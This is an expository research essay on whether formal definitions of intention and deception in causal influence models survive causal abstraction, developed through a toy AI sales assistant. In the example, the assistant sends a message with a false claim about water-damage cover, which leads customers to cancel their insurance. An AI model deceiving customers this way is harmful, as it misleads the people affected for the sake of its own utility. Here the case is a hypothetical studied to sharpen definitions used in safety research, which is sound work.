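# Do verdicts of intention and deception survive causal abstraction?

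## Two causal models of the same system

A causal model describes a system by a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes. Researchers in AI safety use such models to define precisely words that people otherwise apply to machines intuitively. When a causal model marks which variables an AI system decides and which make up its goal, applying a formal definition of incentive, intention or deception to the model gives a verdict, which is a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether the system intended a particular outcome. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) lists blame, intent, harm, manipulation and incentives to control a variable among the notions that researchers have defined on such models.

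A verdict of intention or deception is relative to a causal model, and one system can have many models. A record of a sale can list everything the customer did after reading a message, or only that a message went out and the customer reacted. The software that wrote the message can be described in terms of its individual computing units, and perhaps also in terms of what it expects and wants. Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one. Whether a verdict survives the simplification is a separate question, which can be raised with an invented example small enough to work through by hand.

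### A sales assistant and its two messages

An AI sales assistant sends a customer either a plain message or a promotional one. The promotional message contains a discount, which makes the customer buy. It also contains a false statement that the product comes with cover for water damage, which makes the customer cancel some existing insurance. The plain message leads to neither. Four variables describe this. D is the message, 0 for plain and 1 for promotional. A is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the customer cancels the insurance and 0 otherwise. U is the assistant's utility, the quantity it tries to make large. The equations are:

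- A = D
- I = D
- U = 10A − D

A sale adds 10 to the assistant's utility, and sending the promotional message subtracts 1. The plain message therefore gives a utility of 0 and the promotional one gives 9, so an assistant that maximises utility sends the promotional message.

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here the arrows run from D to A, from D to I, from A to U, and, because of the cost, directly from D to U. No arrow leaves I, so the customer's loss of cover has no effect on U. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a story with nearly the same graph, in which Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob cares about the money and not the car, though he knows that the car will burn.

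These equations are deterministic. Causal models represent chance with exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. A could have an exogenous variable E, equal to 1 if the customer can afford the product, and I could have another, F, equal to 1 if the customer has any insurance to cancel. The equations would then be A = D × E and I = D × F. A setting assigns a value to every exogenous variable, and the setting and the message together determine all the other variables. If E is 1 with probability 0.8, the promotional message has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and the plain message still has 0. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) requires the exogenous variables to be independent of one another. Anything that affected both reactions, such as whether the customer opens the message, would therefore have to be an ordinary variable with arrows to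 A and I. In the basic version of the example, E = F = 1 in every setting, which restores the three original equations.

### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, overriding its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose a relative buys the product on the customer's behalf whatever the message was, which sets A to 1. The assistant's utility is then 10 × 1 − 0 = 10 with the plain message and 10 × 1 − 1 = 9 with the promotional one, so the plain message becomes the better choice. Suppose instead the customer's insurer goes bankrupt and the cover disappears regardless, which sets I to 1. The utilities stay at 0 and 9, because U does not depend on I.

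Setting a variable is different from observing it. An analyst who sees in the records that a customer bought can infer that the message was promotional, and hence that the customer also cancelled the insurance. If the analyst knows that a relative made the purchase, neither inference holds. This matters here because purchase and cancellation always occur together, so the analyst needs interventions to separate them. Nobody could learn from ordinary sales records, however many there were, that only one of the two feeds into the assistant's utility.

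An intervention can also replace an equation with another equation instead of a fixed value. Replacing I = D with I = 0 could model a customer who checks the small print, and a more complex equation could model one who checks only when the discount looks too good.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

D has no equation in the list above because the assistant chooses it. A structural causal influence model, or influence model for short, is a causal model that marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utility. The decisions have no equations until the agent supplies them. The graphical part of an influence model is called an influence diagram, and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes it from an ordinary causal graph by these markings, which the causal graph lacks.

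The agent supplies a policy, a rule by which its decision depends on what it observes. Arrows into a decision variable represent those observations. The sales assistant observes nothing before it writes, so its only two deterministic policies are always sending the plain message and always sending the promotional one. If it could see whether the customer holds insurance, it would have four, because it could choose either message for each of the two observations. Fixing a policy gives D an equation, as every other variable already has. Everitt and colleagues show that the influence model then becomes an ordinary causal model, in which one can intervene and compute expected utilities.

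Policies with equal utility can affect people very differently. In the main example of Ward and colleagues, a recommender system observes whether a user prefers comedy or drama and then shows comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and the system gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. There are nine deterministic policies (three choices for each of two preferences). One optimal policy always matches the preference and another always shows addictive content, so both always get 1. If we replace the user's equation with one for a person who isn't tempted by addictive content, the matching policy still gets 1 but the addictive policy gets 0. The two policies therefore get the same utility in the original model through different causal paths, and a definition of intention has to capture this kind of difference.

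Ward and colleagues allow an influence model to represent either the agent's beliefs about the world or the world itself. In the sales example, the two readings agree because the assistant's beliefs are correct. It knows that the discount sells the product and that the false statement will leave the customer without the insurance.

Earlier work on intention used equally small models. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. The model has one variable for the action, one for whether the five die, and one for whether the one dies. The five die if the agent does nothing, and the one dies if the agent pulls the lever. The two outcomes are separate variables, like A and I in the sales example, but a modeller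 could have used a single variable for who dies.

### The customer as a second agent

So far, two equations have represented the customer, but customers also make decisions. To model this, we can mark A and I as the customer's decisions, let the customer observe D, and add a utility for the customer. The result is a causal game, which is an influence model with several agents. As before, choosing a policy for each agent turns the game into an ordinary causal model. If the customer's policy is to buy and to cancel whenever the promotional message arrives, we recover the equations A = D and I = D. The original influence model is therefore this causal game with the customer's policy fixed.

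Agents may change their policies when they learn of an intervention, so Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies, and known to them, from interventions made afterwards. In their job-market example, a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, may go to university before applying to a firm. The firm's automated hiring system has access to the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one.

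Suppose someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge. The hiring system keeps its old policy, and the worker's expected payoff is 7/2 if that policy accepts graduates and −3/2 if it rejects them. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it. A degree now carries no information about temperament, the firm does best by offering everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4. In the sales example, if a manager secretly forced every message to be promotional, customers would react as before. If they knew about this in advance, they might stop believing the claim about water damage, and the equation I = D would no longer hold.

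### The same sale with one variable fewer

A company that reviews thousands of such exchanges may not want separate columns for purchases and cancellations. Suppose it merges A and I into one variable R, "the customer's reaction", whose value is the pair (A, I). The customer can in principle do nothing, only buy, only cancel, or do both, but the messages produce only the first and last of these reactions. The four-variable model is the fine model of the sale, and the three-variable model is the coarse one.

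| | Fine model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | D, A, I, U | D, R, U |
| Customer's behaviour | A = D and I = D | R = (D, D) |
| Assistant's utility | U = 10A − D | U = 10 × (first entry of R) − D |
| Arrows into U | from A and from D | from R and from D |

Both models assign a utility of 0 to the plain message and 9 to the promotional one. The company could simplify further by writing R = 1 for "buys and cancels" and R = 0 for "does neither", which shortens the utility to 10R − D. R would then have no value for a customer who buys and keeps the insurance, a case that no message produces but an intervention could.

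An abstraction map takes each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse one. Beckers and Halpern (2019) warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against replacing several variables by their sum when different combinations with the same sum lead to different outcomes. In the sale, suppose the company recorded only A + I, the number of things the customer did. A customer who only buys and a customer who only cancels would both count as 1, yet after a plain message the assistant's utility is 10 in one case and 0 in the other, so no equation could give U from D and the sum. The pair (A, I) avoids this problem because it keeps everything that U depends on.

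Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome was part of its reason for choosing its policy. We can use this definition in each model to ask whether the assistant intended the customer to lose cover. In the fine model, the loss of cover is the variable I, and no arrow leads from I to the assistant's utility. In the coarse model, the loss of cover is one of the two parts of a value of R, and an arrow leads from R to the utility. The messages, the customer and the utility the assistant receives are the same in both models, but we have to apply the definition to different variables.

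The general question is when a map from a fine causal model to a coarse one preserves a verdict of intention or deception. If every acceptable map does, the choice of variables is a matter of convenience. Otherwise, the claim "the system intended this" is incomplete unless it specifies a model.

### From neurons to beliefs

People who study minds can seldom go back to a fine model and read off its variables, as we can with A and I in the sales example. Beckers and Halpern motivate their theory by observing that one can try to understand human behaviour through the firing of neurons or through high-level variables such as beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask what would make a model with beliefs in it faithful to a model with neurons in it. The definitions that matter for AI safety start at the higher level, with a decision, some outcomes and a utility already in the model.

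The finest causal model of a neural network has one variable for every number the network computes between input and output. A language model with 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word), produces about 131 million such numbers while reading a thousand tokens, not counting its intermediate calculations. None of these variables is named "belief" or "outcome", and none of them is "the customer will cancel". If the sales assistant is a network of this kind, the single letter D stands for all of them.

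People have the detailed causal model of a neural network in full, but they cannot interpret it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares a large network with the weather or an economy, where vast numbers of small variables interact, but notes that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a network exactly. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) draws the same contrast with the sciences, where the detailed model usually only approximates a truth that nobody has access to.

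Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, respond by proposing a coarse model and testing it against the network. They pair each variable of the coarse model with a group of neurons, and call this pairing an alignment. One group might represent "the customer will buy" and another "the customer will cancel". One group might also represent both, or the two groups might overlap; Geiger and colleagues regard concepts spread across overlapping sets of neurons as the typical case. A researcher who finds a single group that tracks both reactions has good reason to give it a single name. The researcher has then made the same choice the company made with R, but inside the assistant instead of in the sales records.

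Although the definitions of intention and the theory of abstraction both use causal models with interventions, no published theorem seems to connect them for intention or for deception. Yet anyone who wants a verdict on a trained network has to choose coarse variables before applying a definition, because the definitions require a decision, an outcome and a utility, and a network provides only activations.

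## What an exact abstraction map guarantees

Anyone who replaces a detailed model with a few coarse variables needs to check that both still describe the same system. Agreement with ordinary records isn't enough, because a model of the sale in which buying the product makes the customer cancel the insurance would fit those records perfectly. Theories of causal abstraction therefore compare the two models under interventions. The proposals differ in detail, but *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) describes a common pattern in which researchers define a map between the models and require it to be consistent under interventions.

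### Two routes to the same state

The consistency requirement involves three functions. The abstraction map τ sends each fine state to a coarse state. A second function, ω, translates each fine intervention into a coarse one. A third, σ, sends each setting of the fine exogenous variables to a setting of the coarse ones. The consistency equation is:

τ(fine(e, i)) = coarse(σ(e), ω(i))

Here fine(e, i) is the state that the fine model reaches in setting e after intervention i, and coarse(σ(e), ω(i)) is the state that the coarse model reaches after the translated intervention. On the left side we intervene and then simplify, while on the right we simplify first. In an exact abstraction, both orders give the same coarse state for every setting and every allowed intervention. An approximate abstraction allows a limited mismatch.

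Take the coarse model of the sale in which R is the pair (A, I). Suppose the assistant sends the plain message and someone sets A to 1 and I to 0. The fine model gives D = 0, A = 1, I = 0 and U = 10, which simplifies to D = 0, R = (1, 0) and U = 10. If we simplify first and then intervene, the intervention becomes "set R to (1, 0)", and the coarse equation for U also gives 10 × 1 − 0 = 10.

The sum A + I fails this test because setting (A, I) to (1, 0) and setting it to (0, 1) both translate into "set the sum to 1" but lead to different utilities. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) use "abstract invariance condition" for the assumption that fine interventions with the same translation have the same effects. They point out that most existing definitions of abstraction are not well defined without it.

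### Ninety-nine voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each advertisement, each vote, and the total number of votes in favour. An exogenous variable for each voter determines how that person would vote under each combination of advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, replaces the votes with the totals G1, G2 and G3 of three groups of 33 voters, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won. The 2^99 possible voting patterns (about 6 × 10^29) become 34^3 = 39,304 combinations of group totals.

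Suppose the campaign runs only the first advertisement, and 20 voters in the first group, 15 in the second and 18 in the third then vote in favour. The fine model gives all 99 individual votes, 53 of them in favour, which simplify to the three group totals and a win. Setting the advertisements the same way in the coarse model must give the same totals and the same winner. This is possible if each group's exogenous variable records how many of its members would vote in favour under each of the four combinations of advertisements. The function σ computes these counts from the individual voters' dispositions.

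Beckers and Halpern first allow interventions only on the advertisements, but some interventions on votes also have a translation. An intervention that makes 25 members of the first group vote in favour and the other 8 against translates to "set G1 to 25". It doesn't matter which 25, because only the total affects the result. It would matter if voter 3's vote counted twice. A majority would then require 51 of the 100 weighted votes. With 25 votes in favour from the other groups, the total would be 51 if voter 3 were among the 25 in the first group and 50 otherwise.

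Setting voter 3's vote to "in favour" and leaving the other votes alone has no translation, even when all votes count equally. G1 can then take any value from 1 to 33 but not 0, and no intervention on G1 has that effect.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The consistency equation is easy to satisfy if the modeller can freely choose the functions and the allowed interventions, so Beckers and Halpern give a series of increasingly strict definitions. The first is *exact transformation*, which Rubenstein and co-authors introduced in 2017 for models with a probability distribution over exogenous settings. It requires that, for every allowed fine intervention, simplifying the fine states gives the same distribution as the coarse model under the translated intervention. Every allowed coarse intervention must also be the translation of some allowed fine one. Finally, the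 translation must respect inclusion, so that adding to a fine intervention never removes anything from its translation.

Under some distributions, a coarse model can pass the test even though it differs from the fine model. In the version of the sale with chance, A = D × E, where E is 1 if the customer can afford the product. If the distribution makes E = 1 certain, a coarse model with the equation A = D passes, although it is wrong about every customer who cannot afford the product. A *uniform transformation* has to work for every distribution over the fine model, each matched with a suitable distribution over the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a function σ that satisfies the consistency equation in every setting. They also prove that one uniform transformation followed by another is again uniform, so a modeller can simplify in stages.

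Uniformity still doesn't constrain the choice of ω, and one of Beckers and Halpern's counterexamples depends on this. Restated with the sale's variables, it uses two models that contain only D and I. In the first, the message causes the cancellation, so I = D. In the second, each variable depends only on its own exogenous variable. The first model allows only interventions that set D, and the second allows only interventions that set D and I to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "set D to 1" into "set D and I to 1". Both models then end in the state D = I = 1, and the same holds for 0. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although the message causes the cancellation only in the first.

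*Abstraction*, the next definition, removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. A fine intervention is compatible with the fine states in which the variables it sets have the chosen values. If τ maps the set of these states exactly onto the set of states compatible with some coarse intervention, ω translates the fine intervention into that coarse one. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no translation. When τ leaves every state unchanged, "set D to 1" can only translate into itself, and the two models give different results for I.

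Abstraction also requires τ to reach every coarse state. Otherwise the coarse model could be more detailed than the fine model. For example, it could contain an extra switch that is on in every state τ produces, with arbitrary equations for when the switch is off. The same requirement rules out an extreme case in which two unrelated models each have a single setting with probability 1 and allow no interventions. Without it, sending every state of one model to the actual state of the other would count as an abstraction, since the transformation is exact. Beckers and Halpern write that uniformity already excludes this pair, but that seems to be a slip, because a map that sends everything to one state gives the same coarse distribution for every fine distribution.

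*Strong abstraction* adds that every intervention on the coarse variables must be the translation of some fine intervention. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, where one coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can limit the values the other can take. The coarse model is an abstraction if we only ever set both counts together, but it isn't a strong one.

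Finally, a *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which τ computes each coarse variable from its own cluster of fine variables. The clusters don't overlap, and τ does not depend on fine variables outside them. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most common kind in practice, and they conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive under a few minor technical conditions. Schooltink and Zennaro (2025), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, show that constructive abstraction is equivalent to two other notions, one of which is based on causal graphs whose nodes are groups of variables. This adds some support for treating it as the standard notion.

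The model with R is a constructive abstraction of the sale, yet it lacks the fine model's intervention that made the plain message the better choice. In that intervention, a relative buys the product whatever the message was, so A is set to 1 and I keeps its equation. R can then be only (1, 0) or (1, 1), so setting A alone has no translation. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions that edit an equation, which include "set the first entry of R to 1 and leave the second as it was". Under the definitions of Beckers and Halpern, the consistency equation does not cover this intervention.

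### Leaving out, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues decompose constructive abstraction into three operations called marginalization, variable merge and value merge. Each removes different information about the sale.

Marginalization leaves variables out. If we leave out A, we substitute its equation wherever A appears, and U = 10A − D becomes U = 10D − D = 9D. The messages still have utilities of 0 and 9, but the model can no longer represent a customer who receives the discount and doesn't buy. If we leave out I instead, no other equation changes.

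A variable merge turns several variables into one. For example, A and I become the pair R. The merged variable keeps every combination of the original values, and we lose only the ability to intervene on the original variables separately. Merging can also create cycles. If we merged D with U, the new variable and the purchase would depend on each other. Geiger and colleagues allow such cycles in their coarse models, while Beckers and Halpern consider only acyclic models, mainly to simplify the exposition.

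A value merge treats several values of one variable as the same. The abstract invariance condition allows this only if the merged values have the same effects on the other variables. The utility depends only on the first entry of R, so we can merge (0, 0) with (0, 1) into "does not buy" and (1, 0) with (1, 1) into "buys". This gives the same model as leaving out I from the start. Merging (1, 0) with (0, 1), which gives the sum A + I, fails because the two values differ in their first entry. Whether a merge is acceptable therefore depends on which other variables the model includes. If it also included the cost of repairing water damage, which depends on whether the customer has cover, then (1, 0) and (1, 1) would have different effects and we could no longer merge them.

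### What the coarse model reveals about the fine one

An exact abstraction is useful because some conclusions carry over from the coarse model to the fine one. In *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove that a causal dependency in the coarse model entails one in the fine model.

For constructive abstractions, a result of this kind follows from the consistency equation. Suppose that changing a coarse variable V changes another coarse variable W while we hold all the other coarse variables fixed. We choose two fine settings of V's cluster, one for each value of V, and a single fine setting for the clusters of the variables we hold fixed. This gives two fine interventions that differ only in V's cluster, and both have translations. By the consistency equation, the resulting fine states must simplify to different values of W, so W's cluster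 must differ between them. Some variable in V's cluster therefore affects some variable in W's cluster, possibly through variables that the coarse model leaves out.

The theorem guarantees its conclusion for at least one variable in the cluster, but not necessarily for all of them. In the coarse sale, the arrow from R to U guarantees that at least one half of the customer's reaction, A or I, affects the utility, though in fact only A does.

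Dependencies in the fine model can also vanish from the coarse one. Suppose we record only whether the assistant's utility is positive. The utility is 10 or 9 if the customer buys and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the new variable always equals A. The fine model has an arrow from the message to the utility because the promotional message lowers the utility by 1, but the coarse model has no such arrow. A missing arrow in an exact abstraction is therefore no evidence that the system lacks the dependency.

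Kerkhove and colleagues' other result concerns strategic models, which represent what agents can bring about. They had earlier shown how to build such a model from a causal one in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025). The strategic model is a graph whose nodes are states, and the agents' actions lead from one state to another. Each action corresponds to an intervention on an agent's variable. One of their examples is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. When there is an obstacle ahead and the driver is distracted, the graph has 13 states: one at the start, four after the driver and the detector have acted, and eight after the assistant has acted too.

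The 2026 result shows that abstraction commutes with this kind of construction. Simplifying the causal model and then building the strategic model gives the same result as building the strategic model and then simplifying it. This comes closer to dealing with agents than anything in Beckers and Halpern, but the 2025 construction takes the set of agent variables as given, so someone must first decide which parts of the system act.

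### Models and actions in the world

The consistency equation relates two models to each other, but it doesn't relate either one to the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) distinguishes interventions, which are operations on a model, from actions, which people carry out. Testing a causal model requires an interpretation, which specifies which actions count as each intervention. Roughly, a model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the effects of those actions.

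A valid fine model can have an invalid abstraction. We can adapt another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, in which the fine variables are an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the coarse variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. No variable affects any other in either model. The coarse model is an abstraction if the allowed interventions set all three fine variables at once. If the object has a mass of 1 kg and moves at 1 m/s at a height of 1 m, its energies are 0.5 and 9.81 joules. If somebody then doubles only the mass, as the fine model allows, the energies rise to 1 and 19.62 joules. If we interpret this action as setting the kinetic energy to 1, the coarse model wrongly predicts that the potential energy stays at 9.81.

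A defender of the coarse model could reply that the action was really an intervention on both energies, but that reply is available whenever a prediction fails. If an action counts as an intervention on kinetic energy alone only when potential energy behaves as the model predicts, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under any circular interpretation of this kind, every model that fits the observational data is interventionally valid. They also list four desirable properties of interpretations and prove that any interpretation with all four is circular. Causal models can still be tested under non-circular interpretations, of which the paper analyses five, but someone who claims to have intervened on a coarse variable should specify in advance which actions count as interventions on it.

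### Decisions, alternatives and minimal sets

Verdicts of intention need more structure than a causal model has. The consistency equation does not distinguish a utility from any other variable. We could replace U in the sale with its negative, D − 10A, without losing information, and the equation would still hold for every intervention. But if we still call the variable a utility, the promotional message now scores −9 and the plain one 0, so an assistant that maximises it sends the plain message. Recording only whether the utility is positive can turn a preference into a tie. When a relative buys the product regardless, the plain message scores 10 and the promotional one 9 in the fine model, but both score the same in the coarse model. An analyst who wants the coarse utility to rank the assistant's options as the fine one does must impose that as a separate condition.

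Abstraction can also change the division into agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe that existing work on abstraction concerns models without agents. They extend it by adding variables that represent the equations and policies themselves, so that a map between models also covers how policies respond to one another. Their example is an actor-critic learning system, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the resulting reward. The fine model has two agents, an actor that maximises the predicted reward and a critic that minimises its prediction error. The coarse model has one agent, which maximises the reward itself. They prove that the coarse model is a strong abstraction of the fine model in the extended sense. By the usual graphical test, neither agent in the fine model has an incentive to influence the state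 of the environment, but the agent in the coarse model does.

Even the fine model in this example is a convenient simplification. The LessWrong post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* objects that an algorithm for discovering agents in the actor-critic system starts from variables neatly labelled as decisions, utilities or chance events. A graph of the system's whole training history would have on the order of one node per parameter per training step, and none of them would come with such a label.

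The alternatives open to an agent may also differ between the models. An assistant that can see whether the customer holds insurance has four deterministic policies. Once we fix any one policy, Beckers and Halpern's definition lets us omit the observation, because it permits one exogenous variable to affect both the message and the cancellation. But if we then mark D as a decision in the smaller model, no arrow leads into it and only two policies remain. We can no longer compare what the assistant did with the policy of sending the promotional message only to customers without insurance.

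Finally, definitions of cause and intention often require a smallest set of variables that makes the difference. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Kerkhove and colleagues use in their 2025 paper, excludes any set if part of it would suffice. Suppose the assistant has sent the promotional message and received a utility of 9. In the fine model, the purchase is a cause of that utility, because without it the utility would have been −1. The purchase and the cancellation together are not a cause, because the purchase suffices. In the coarse model, R = (1, 1) is the value of a single variable, which has no smaller part, so it counts as a cause of the utility even though it includes the cancellation.

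## Incentive and intention defined on a causal model

The formal definitions of incentive and intention both compare an agent's utility in an influence model with its utility after an intervention. An incentive concerns what any optimal agent could gain or lose through a variable, while an intention concerns why a particular agent chose its policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the formal definition of intention as an open problem, and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". Two of the proposed definitions of intention use causal models, and the later one builds on the earlier.

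### The instrumental control incentive

An agent might gain from a change that it has no means of producing. A chess program would profit if its opponent resigned at once, so an early definition gave it an incentive to control the resignation. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, proposed to count only effects that the agent's own decision can have. Everitt and colleagues call this refined notion an instrumental control incentive. Let o be what the agent observes before deciding, and let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some observation o and some decision d give:

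E(U with X set to X_d | o) ≠ E(U | o)

Only X responds to the hypothetical decision d. The rest of the model still receives the optimal policy's decision. In the sale, the assistant observes nothing, and its only optimal policy sends the promotional message for a utility of 9. If we set the purchase A to the value it would have under the plain message, the customer doesn't buy but the assistant still sends the promotional message. The utility falls to 10 × 0 − 1 = −1, so there is an incentive on the purchase. If we instead set the cancellation I to its value under the plain message, the customer keeps the insurance and the utility is still 9, so there is no incentive on the cancellation.

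Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility. "Admits" means that some choice of equations and probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. If no path leads from D to X, then X_d is the same for every d. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. For the converse, they show that for any such path, one can construct equations under which D affects the utility through X.

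A path from D through A to U is therefore necessary for an incentive on A, but not sufficient. Suppose A had a third value for customers who buy two of the product, and the assistant earned money only from those customers. The path would remain, but if no message ever led a customer to buy two, the assistant would have no incentive on A.

Designers can apply the criterion before they know any of the numbers. If a recommender's utility comes from clicks, there is a path from its posts to that utility through the user's opinions, which the posts can change. Everitt and colleagues remove this path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. *MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate results and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive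 to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action leads to and the two rewards for that action. Hammond and colleagues note that the theory behind such results covers only one agent making one decision.

### Trolleys and reasons

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. In the trolley problem, suppose each death lowers the agent's utility by 1. Pulling the lever kills one man and gives −1, while doing nothing kills five and gives −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would give 0, and the agent would have no reason to pull the lever. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, doing nothing would give −6, and the agent would still pull the lever. By this test, the agent intends to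 save the five but not to kill the one.

The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the man's death. If the agent pulls the lever but we set the man's fate to what it would have been had the agent done nothing, he lives and the utility rises from −1 to 0. The incentive requires only that the decision's effect on the variable changes the agent's utility, so it includes effects the agent would rather avoid.

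An agent may have several reasons for an act, so the formal definition uses sets of variables. An agent who does *a* intends to affect each variable in a set if fixing the whole set at the values *a* would give it makes some alternative act at least as good as *a*, and fixing any smaller part of the set does not.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's variants, the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. If each death counts as −1, doing nothing has a utility of −15. That rises to −10 if the five are safe anyway, −6 if the man dies anyway, and −1 if both are guaranteed, which equals the utility of pulling the lever. The agent loses its reason to pull the lever only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so it intends both. Without the second property, any irrelevant outcome could be added to the set and count as intended.

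In the harder loop version of the problem, the side track rejoins the main track, so the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for whether the trolley hits him, whether he dies and whether it stops in time, with the first causing the other two. If the hit were guaranteed, doing nothing would give −1, the same as pulling the lever, so the agent intends the hit. If only the death were guaranteed, doing nothing would give −6, so the agent does not intend the death.

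They then drop the variable for the hit and let the death itself stop the trolley. If the death is guaranteed, the five are now saved even when the agent does nothing. Doing nothing then gives −1, so the agent intends to kill the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention depends on the choice of variables, but they do not ask whether one model is an abstraction of the other.

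Adding a variable can also make an outcome intended. In another of their examples, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each, so studying gives 19. Without studying, a guaranteed job gives 10, and guaranteed grades give 20 because the job follows. The grades suffice on their own, so no minimal set contains the job, and the student does not intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this verdict unsatisfactory and add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the student values the accomplishment instead of the grades, not studying gives 10 when either the accomplishment or the job is guaranteed, and 20 when both are. Only guaranteeing both beats the 19 from studying, so the student now intends both.

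Verdicts also depend on which alternatives are considered. A philanthropist can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 and running either programme costs 1, so the options are worth 8, 6 and 0, and he chooses the first. Compared with doing nothing, he intends both the schools and the clinics, because guaranteeing only one of them would make doing nothing worth at most 5. If the second programme is also an alternative, guaranteeing the 5 schools makes it worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. This is more than the 8 from the first programme, so guaranteeing the schools alone is enough to change his choice, and he no longer intends the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore leave the reference set of alternatives to the modeller, and suggest a default action or a socially expected one.

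So far, the definition only identifies which variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable and that value is the best of those the agent considers possible.

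### Guaranteeing an outcome in chosen settings

Ward and colleagues replace the second step with a more precise guarantee, and they compare policies instead of single acts. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to some set Y of variables. Each variable in Y has a set of settings in which we guarantee its outcome, and e is one of the settings for O.
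2. Some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set satisfies E_π(U) ≤ E_π̂(U with Y guaranteed).
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

Guaranteeing an outcome here means setting the variable to the value it would have had under π. Ward and colleagues use a *contextual intervention*, which does this in the chosen settings and keeps the variable's ordinary equation in all others.

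The basic sale has only one setting. The assistant's policy is to send the promotional message, and the only alternative is to send the plain one. We can compare the assistant's utility of 9 with the utility of the plain message under each possible guarantee.

| Guaranteed with the plain message | Utility | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The cancellation, I = 1 | 0 | No |
| The purchase, A = 1 | 10 | Yes |
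| Both | 10 | Yes, but the purchase suffices |

The purchase alone is a minimal set, so the assistant intends it. The cancellation is not in any minimal set, so the customer's loss of cover is a side-effect. The assistant knows that the false statement will cause the loss, but the loss is not part of its reason for sending the message.

The assistant knows that purchase and cancellation always occur together. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that an agent who intends one outcome need not intend every outcome it knows to be equivalent. Ward et al.'s definition can allow for this because the guarantee can secure one outcome without the other, which no policy can do.

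An agent can still be to blame for a side-effect. Ward and colleagues aim to capture direct intent. The broader legal notion of indirect or oblique intent also includes nearly certain side-effects, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. By that standard, the assistant would indirectly intend the loss of cover. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover such cases.

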